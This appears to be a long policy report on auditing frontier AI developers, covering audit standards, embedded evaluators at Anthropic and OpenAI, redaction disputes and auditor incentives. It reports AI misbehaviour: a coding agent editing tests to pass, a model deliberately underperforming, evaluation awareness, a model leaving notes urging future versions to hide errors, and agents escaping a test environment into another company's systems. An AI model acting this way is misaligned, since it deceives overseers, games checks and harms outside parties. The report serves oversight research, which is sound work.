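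Brundage proposes building what he calls "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities, Kahn reported. This is reasonable for information security, where experienced testers already exist. The paper also suggests training academics and accrediting auditors in specialities such as biosecurity. But when several organisations share an audit, each may assume that another has checked the research cluster. The paper therefore proposes that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit.

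Auditors may also avoid the most dangerous systems, since a small firm that misjudged one could face claims far larger than its fee. The paper proposes carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. It describes broad coverage at the lower levels as likely to be achievable, but gives no worked estimate of how many people that would take.

### Standards to audit against

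A developer could pass an audit by promising very little. If its policy required the monitor to catch only half of all attacks, or gave no number, the auditor could report full compliance and readers would learn almost nothing about safety. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's launch, observed that no standards existed for auditing AI's safety and security. Krywko found in September 2026 there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

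*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the problem and recommends that auditors check developers against laws and good practice as well as the developers' own promises, keeping the goals stable while methods change. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, is a start, but it covers the evaluator's independence and access, not how good a safeguard has to be. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one.

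In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California's governor also asked a group of experts whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

A developer can train its monitor to pass the tests listed in a detailed standard, as with any published benchmark. If the standard is vague, the developer can look for a lenient auditor. The paper compromises by requiring certain evidence but leaving its interpretation to the auditor. A second auditor could repeat some audits with the same access to check whether the first auditor's judgement is reliable. If the two often disagreed, readers would know not to put much weight on either opinion.

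### False assurance

An audit could also make people trust a system more than they should. A hospital manager who reads that a model has passed an AAL-1 audit may conclude that it is safe for patients, when the auditor tested one system for three weeks and believed most of what the company told her. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the whole field, but concedes that this level of work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

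The authors reply that even limited outside evidence is better than a company's self-assessment, and that stating the level tells readers how far to rely on the result. This should work for an insurer with expert staff. It will probably work less well for the public, who still misunderstand financial audits. Many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance, a difference auditors call the *expectations gap*. Public summaries of AI audits could reduce the confusion by stating, next to the conclusion, the main thing the auditor took on trust.

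An AI audit partly resembles a financial audit. A system card is like a company's accounts, safeguards are like its internal controls, and checking the job list against the chip records is like checking the accounts against a bank statement. But financial auditors have money as a common unit, and most transactions leave a record with someone outside the company. An AI developer, by contrast, can loosen a filter without using more computing power or informing anyone else. AI auditors should therefore be more cautious than financial auditors when they find no sign of a problem.

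Even an accurate audit can give false comfort if the company ignores it. Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen, director of CDT's AI Governance Lab, arguing that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The paper similarly describes its proposals as depending on, or at least strongly benefiting from, whistleblower protection, requirements for developers to publish information, and clear legal liability for harm.

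### Cost and the pace of development

The fees are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Twenty AAL-1 audits would cost $6 million to $12 million at the paper's estimate, much less than the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. But a start-up with little money could find even one hard to afford, and CDT warns of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some small companies might decide not to launch a product, and suggests letting regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions. It also says that automation should make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

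Speed is a harder problem than cost. A model can change even during a 20-day evaluation, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. The paper proposes continuous monitoring, with findings that lapse when a material change occurs, but acknowledges that nobody has agreed what counts as material. Auditors could never keep up if every change to a filter cancelled a finding. But if only a new model cancelled it, the research team in the example could stop using the monitor the day after the audit and the finding would still stand.

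Newer models may also make auditors' evidence harder to trust. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce varied the apparent identity of a model's user while keeping the tasks the same. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Some older models revealed in their reasoning that they had identified the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who tests a model through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random samples of real use does not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors could sample real use and also look for new problems, but Steinhardt says the field does not yet know how to solve the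 underlying problem.

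## Evaluators working inside the companies

Outsiders need a company's own records to sample how a model behaves in real use. In 2026 several developers began to provide these records to outside evaluators embedded in the company. The arrangements differ widely in what the evaluators can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed. Early in training, the agent cheats in 8 per cent of attempts by editing the tests that its code has to pass. The developer adds a penalty for editing the tests, and by the end of training the grader detects no cheating. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the grader does not detect. An evaluator who receives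 only the finished model, and whose tests resemble the grader's, would find no cheating in either case. With the earlier checkpoints, the grading code and the records of individual attempts, she could check whether other kinds of cheating became more common after the penalty was added.

Apollo Research calls this a *training-run assessment* and argues that outsiders should conduct such assessments routinely. The assessor would examine checkpoints, training data, tasks, rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo thinks that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo plans to offer training-run assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from the argument.

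Apollo's own results give the argument some support. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in Apollo's tests, and in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In July it reported that reinforcement learning in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. If so, a fall in visible misbehaviour might mean only that models have learned what graders look for.

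The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how the two kinds of evidence can differ. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. But OpenAI had found that during training the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These findings are compatible, since a model can leave such notes without posing a catastrophic risk, but an outsider deciding what to test next would want to know about the notes.

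Tests before release can also come too late, because developers put new models to work inside the company first. In its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR gave this as a reason not to rely on such tests. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into another company's systems, and no customer had to use a model for that to happen.

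An embedded evaluator can look at training and internal use as they happen. If a reward changed halfway through a run, she can ask the engineer why, and ask for more records if the answer surprises her. The company could send much of this material to an office elsewhere, so working on site matters less than being free to follow a lead. Working on site helps most with problems she would not have known to ask about.

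### How the arrangements developed in 2026

A year before its embedded assessments, OpenAI had a narrower view of outside assessment. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards or add evidence to them.

METR then began examining the companies themselves. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, resulted from a pilot in February and March in which developers shared non-public information. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in such pilots and dates a second round to August to October. In March it published the results of a separate exercise in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring to look for weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

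The Hugging Face breach in July brought two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research into OpenAI at short notice. They at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

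In a planned pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the company's internal monitoring of its agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and had them use company devices that stayed on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this.

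On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator later that month. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and looking for misaligned behaviour. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity in this area, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers.

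On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. It also described a three-tier system of access for its other partners, which include SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally.

### The terms

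The table lists seven arrangements. The terms at OpenAI come mainly from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes. The terms for METR's team at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A dash marks a term that these accounts do not specify.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Systems open to them | Contact with staff | Who pays | Who may redact | Who controls publication |
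|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July pilot | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | METR takes no payment; Redwood — | OpenAI; evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Evaluators, but only a broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; duration — | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Staff encouraged to share information as with a colleague | METR takes no payment | Anthropic, within narrow categories | METR |
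| Accenture at Anthropic | — | Training and development, at a level "comparable to an employee's" | Can speak directly to employees | Anthropic | — | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models and periods, with checkpoints, code and training data | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | — | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo, in two reports |
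| METR at OpenAI, from November | — | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | METR takes no payment | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | — | — | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Models' internal activity, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | — | Goodfire will publish some findings |

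METR can afford to refuse payment partly because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The November agreements cover different kinds of work. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to safety research than to an audit. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. In a second stage, planned for 2027, it would also examine how the results affect decisions to release a model. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within a single training run. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope in November.

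Apollo has the most precisely defined task, which is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, finding no attempts in internal records is much weaker evidence that there were none. The first claim needs separate evidence about what training rewarded, and it is the claim for which checkpoints and training records should add the most to ordinary tests. Apollo's conclusions will cover only the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI.

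### The evaluators' own conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's proposal, gives a standard to compare these terms with. It sets five conditions:

1. *Independence.* Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and do not make any reward depend on their findings.
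2. *Several viewpoints.* Each company embeds more than one organisation, and evaluators can say where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. *Transparency.* Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit. They can also speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. *Protection from retaliation.* Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and can expect their funding to continue.
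5. *Access.* Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can speak candidly with relevant staff one to one.

Of the seven, METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. METR takes no fee and has wide access, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic does withhold customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and the architecture of its models. The letter allows an exception for customers' and other third parties' data, but not specifically for architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if they really matter to an assessment, but Anthropic itself judges whether they do.

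Accenture meets the condition on independence least well. Anthropic is paying for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture was Anthropic's business partner before this. They announced that partnership in December 2025, and it includes a business group that they run together. Anthropic's criteria for embedded evaluators rule out financial or operational dependence on the developer. Accenture may not be dependent, since it is large enough to survive losing one client. But a finding that damaged Claude's reputation could also damage Accenture's business of helping companies use it. The letter's rule against other significant business would cover this conflict.

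Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that a developer might one day buy still has something to lose by embarrassing that developer.

OpenAI has met the letter's call for several organisations by choosing four, but it has mostly given them separate questions. The best reason to have several is to see whether two teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. OpenAI's arrangement will give few chances to do this, except perhaps where Apollo and METR overlap on misaligned behaviour during training. Anthropic could run such a comparison by asking Accenture and METR to assess the same safeguard separately.

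Few if any terms in these arrangements protect evaluators from lawsuits or a loss of funding after they publish something unflattering. The letter's condition also doesn't protect the employees who talk to them. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage other staff from speaking openly.

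The letter's signatories include heads of organisations that would gain from a requirement to embed evaluators, so its conditions partly reflect what evaluators want. Other signatories, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no such obvious stake. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance also signed, in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall well short of the letter's conditions, presumably because it preferred limited access to none. A voluntary minimum is hard to enforce when an evaluator that insists on it may lose the work.

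METR proposed in October that an assessment should cover internal incidents, undetected harm by agents, whether training might hide evidence of worse misalignment, as in the example of the coding agent, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Investigating an incident would involve reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Ideally, METR would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment of one training run is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed.

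### Redactions and editorial control

Readers of an evaluator's report need to know whether the company changed it. The 2026 arrangements range from some in which evaluators could not disclose redactions to others in which they can publicly criticise cuts.

The July pilot at OpenAI gave readers the least information. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. A reader cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the researchers found nothing or because OpenAI removed what they found. It is reasonable to withhold details of a weakness that attackers could use, but evaluators can say that they left something out without revealing what it was. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

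METR (2026) states that a different dispute arose over the report on the Hugging Face breach, when the investigators and OpenAI could not agree on how to describe some of the redactions. OpenAI also gave feedback on more than the redactions, and the investigators then made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Any careful author would correct errors that a company points out, but changes in emphasis and tone are harder for outsiders to assess because they can make a finding look less serious without altering any facts. METR at least disclosed these changes. OpenAI wrote its own report, informed in part by the investigation, and METR did not see it before publication.

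Anthropic had given METR more freedom in its earlier reviews. When reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text, judged the redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence. METR's embedded team has similar rights. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and if METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

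METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic continued to work with METR after this criticism and gave it deeper access five months later. By early November METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

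Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall between these cases. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that outsiders may still struggle to check how Apollo reached a conclusion if OpenAI limits the supporting evidence.

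Apollo also cannot publish a claim based only on what someone at OpenAI says in conversation. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also makes interviews useful mainly for locating documents. An event that left no record could stay out of the report if OpenAI would not confirm it.

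### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", but many researchers thought that the November agreements did not provide it. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought the access was nothing like an employee's, because the engagements are short and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. He also noted that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary function to check. He suspected OpenAI of retreating from Altman's pledge, because its announcement mentioned the White House accord but not the pledge.

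Two of the researchers who had left OpenAI made similar criticisms. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access, although Altman had already promised much more. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that Tomek Korbak, formerly the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, argued that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Both know the arrangements from the inside, but they left the company in a dispute over outside collaboration.

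Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected especially to the limits on conversation. Assessors can have substantive discussions only with employees on an approved list, and must involve management before they speak to anyone else. They also have no access to the company's internal Slack, where staff might mention a problem informally. An engineer worried about a safeguard may not want to say so in a meeting that a manager knows about. Von Arx thinks employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what they are missing, and an approved list makes that less likely.

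In reply, OpenAI cited the lack of standards for embedded evaluations and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements on what assessors learn informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI also described the agreements as a first phase, in which assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers.

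Altman had made a specific promise, and Anthropic had met something close to it a month earlier, so the absence of standards does not answer the main complaint. The point about a first phase is more persuasive, because a company may reasonably want to test its security arrangements with narrow projects before it opens its systems more widely. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called the assessments reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones, and Apollo described its own pilot as a first step towards wider access and disclosure. The follow-on work planned with Transluce is supposed to bring access to more models and to information about release decisions, so it will show whether the collaborations are becoming broader.

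### Carrying secrets to rivals

Developers worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and Anthropic gave this as the reason for withholding its models' architecture. The worry applies to the evaluators that companies are most likely to choose, since METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture plans to serve several developers.

OpenAI's rule in July that devices had to stay on the premises protects well against file theft. It protects ideas less well, because a researcher can remember a training technique after seeing it once. The rule also has a drawback for evaluators, because a company that owns the device may be able to see what they search for and write.

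METR separates its staff. Its team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This should reduce accidental leaks, but it also prevents colleagues with relevant experience from helping and may make it harder for METR to notice when two companies have the same problem. A channel for reporting serious flaws could allow warnings about shared problems without revealing designs.

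Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. These incidents give developers a reason to prefer that evaluators work on the company's own systems, because a breach at the evaluator would then expose less.

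### Six people and a whole company

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks to spot risks to the public. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's team is there because Anthropic invited it.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He compares them with the whole teams of resident examiners at large banks, who have decades of established procedure behind them. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings, and he would treat their findings as those of a pilot. John Strand,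 who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight that people had been asking for. Strand is comparing it with what existed before, while Krell is comparing it with what the job requires.

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day and a person needs ten minutes to read one. A team of six who did nothing else for eight hours would read 288, or about 3 per cent. If they chose transcripts at random and 1 per cent of all transcripts contained a certain kind of misbehaviour, they would have a 94 per cent chance of finding an example on the first day (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸). But if only one transcript contained a serious attempt at sabotage, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of reading it.

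Six people can therefore learn a good deal about common events by reading transcripts, but to find rare ones they need software to choose which transcripts they read. They could use the company's own monitor, but part of their job is to check it. They could also use AI agents, but the Hugging Face investigators found those unreliable. A sensible compromise would be to stage some sabotage attempts, measure how many the software catches, and read a random sample of the transcripts it doesn't flag.

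The company's decisions are harder to sample. A choice to loosen a safeguard or ignore a warning may appear in only one meeting or message, and a small team will hear of it mainly if somebody mentions it. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague, which could help more here than several extra evaluators. Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, but that number is easier to defend because their task is narrower. Over four months they can put 24 person-months into four claims about agreed models, and nobody should expect them to notice what happens elsewhere in the company.

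## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture to assess Anthropic's safeguards, and OpenAI chose the four organisations that assess OpenAI. Even a careful and honest assessor in this position can lose work by reporting bad news. How much it can lose depends on who hires it, who pays it, and whether anyone checks its reports.

### What an honest report costs

Imagine an audit firm that expects its future work for one developer to be worth $8 million. Its staff find a serious fault, and the partners reckon that a plain account of it would cut the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the firm

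0.4 × $8 million = $3.2 million.

The firm could call the fault minor instead. If a supervisor catches such leniency with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, leniency costs the firm *pF* on average. Honesty is the better business decision only if

*F* > $3.2 million / *p*.

The penalty must exceed $64 million if the supervisor catches 5 per cent of lenient reports, but only $8 million if it catches 40 per cent.

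Few AI evaluators have $64 million. A firm with assets of $10 million cannot lose more than that, so no fine will deter it unless the supervisor catches more than 32 per cent of lenient reports. Catching them means repeating the audit. A supervisor that re-examines one audit in five and recognises leniency three times out of four catches 15 per cent of lenient reports, and needs a penalty above $21 million to deter them.

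Random assignment reduces how much an auditor loses by reporting honestly. If a public body picks next year's auditor by lot, this year's report does not affect whether the firm is chosen again, so honesty no longer costs it the $3.2 million. The developer could still reward leniency with consulting work or a job for the lead auditor, so auditors would still need to face the threat of a penalty for leniency, but a much smaller one might be enough.

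### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these formal safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

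Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year treatment with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants outside the treatment paid 24,000 on average.
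3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. The study calls these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

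Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new terms applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the scheme. Because the same firms became more truthful under the new terms, Duflo and colleagues' result is more hopeful than the psychological research they cite, which suggests that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

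The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, probably because the regulator rarely took tough action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

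The sample was too small to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Even if a pool pays the fee, a plant can still look for a lenient auditor unless auditors are assigned at random. An auditor can also take both the higher fee and a bribe if there are no back-checks.

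The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Two years of data cannot show whether auditors and the people rechecking their work would eventually collude.

### What carries over to a market with few clients

In Gujarat, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent false reports while plants still chose and paid their auditors. This is the finding most relevant to AI, because many proposals for AI audits rely on accreditation. The Gujarat results suggest that accreditation does little unless somebody checks the accredited firms' work.

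Random assignment is harder to copy. The experiment had hundreds of plants and, depending on the year, 34 or 42 audit firms. If a yearly lottery assigned one of four qualified auditors to each of five frontier developers, each developer would have a one in four chance of getting the same auditor as the year before. Auditors also specialise, so a single lottery could waste a biosecurity group's skills by sending it to inspect data centres. A separate lottery for each speciality might have only one or two auditors to draw from.

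A public body could instead appoint an auditor for a single term, perhaps three years, that the developer could not shorten or renew. This would remove the renewal effect without a lottery. It would also give the auditor time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books. They add that reputation may matter more in a concentrated market, because an auditor caught lying has few other potential clients. But they note that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without oversight.

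Back-checking a model evaluation is easier than back-checking a judgement about whether managers take warnings seriously, because a second team can rerun the evaluation on the same saved version of the model and compare the scores. If each audit cost $1 million, repeating one in five would add an average of $200,000 per audit, a small sum for a frontier developer.

The effect on plants' behaviour is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down and often acted on high readings. Very few outside findings about AI models have led to binding action, so more truthful reports might not make developers any more careful.

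### Six designs

The designs below divide the powers over an auditor in different ways. The table describes a typical version of each, applied to frontier developers.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets standards | Who can dismiss | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-paid audit under a supervisor | Developer | Developer | Supervisor | Developer; the supervisor can also bar a firm | Developers look for lenient auditors |
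| Pooled levy | Public body | All developers, by formula | Public body | Public body | Payers lobby to shrink the budget |
| Government-run evaluation | Government | Taxpayers | Government institute | Ministers or legislators | Politics decides what it tests |
| Licensed private regulators | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government sets outcomes; the regulator sets methods | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence | Government neglects to check the regulators |
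| Insurer-led audit | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer | Losses above the policy limit get little attention |
| Permanent public inspectorate | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Regulator, under a law | Regulator | Inspectors fall behind or grow too close to the company |

In the United States, companies pay their own financial auditors. A supervisor created in 2002 decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

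A supervisor's most powerful threat is to bar a firm. If the invented audit firm has three clients worth $8 million each, it could lose $24 million, and the supervisor needs to catch only about 13 per cent of lenient reports for honesty to be more profitable. The threat is less credible when there are few firms. After Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most big companies. METR and the supervisor would both know that barring METR would remove a large share of the people who know how to examine a frontier developer.

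Credit ratings provide some evidence of how client payment affects assessments without strong supervision. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

If developers paid for audits through a pooled levy, the auditor's income would not depend on any one client. Auditing five developers at $1 million each, and repeating one of the five audits, would cost $6 million a year. A public body could divide that cost among the developers in proportion to their revenue or computing power. No developer could opt out and leave the others to pay, as it could with a voluntary test suite. A levy would also make evaluators less dependent on the small set of funders identified in the map of evaluation funding.

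Detailed plans for such a levy in AI are hard to find. American listed companies pay a compulsory fee towards the audit supervisor, but they still hire their own auditors, so the fee is a precedent only for funding supervision. Because so few developers would pay the levy, one might contribute 40 per cent of the budget and have considerable influence over its size. Setting the levy by a formula in law would protect the budget better than negotiating it each year.

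### Licensed private regulators

The most ambitious private design is a *regulatory market*. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield first proposed it for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private firm. Besides auditing its clients, the firm could write rules, monitor compliance and impose fines.

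The reasoning is partly about talent and money. Hadfield and Clark think that governments are too slow to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and that private standards bodies lack the authority to make political choices about AI. They want governments to make those choices and investors to pay for the technology of enforcement. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, apply the model to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to build a biological weapon:

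1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed testing firm.
2. An expert group defines the outcome, such as high confidence that the best known attacks on a model do not help non-state groups make certain toxins.
3. Testing firms submit their methods, and the group licenses those that it judges good enough.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed firm and can later switch to another.
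5. The group keeps checking the firms' results, and restricts, suspends or revokes licences when they fall short.

The firms are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every licensed firm has to achieve the outcome the government sets. This works only if the government can measure that outcome. It can measure road safety by counting car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to show how well a regulator is working. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 82 per cent chance. The expert group would learn little from their records and would have to test the regulators directly, perhaps by planting faults for them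 to find.

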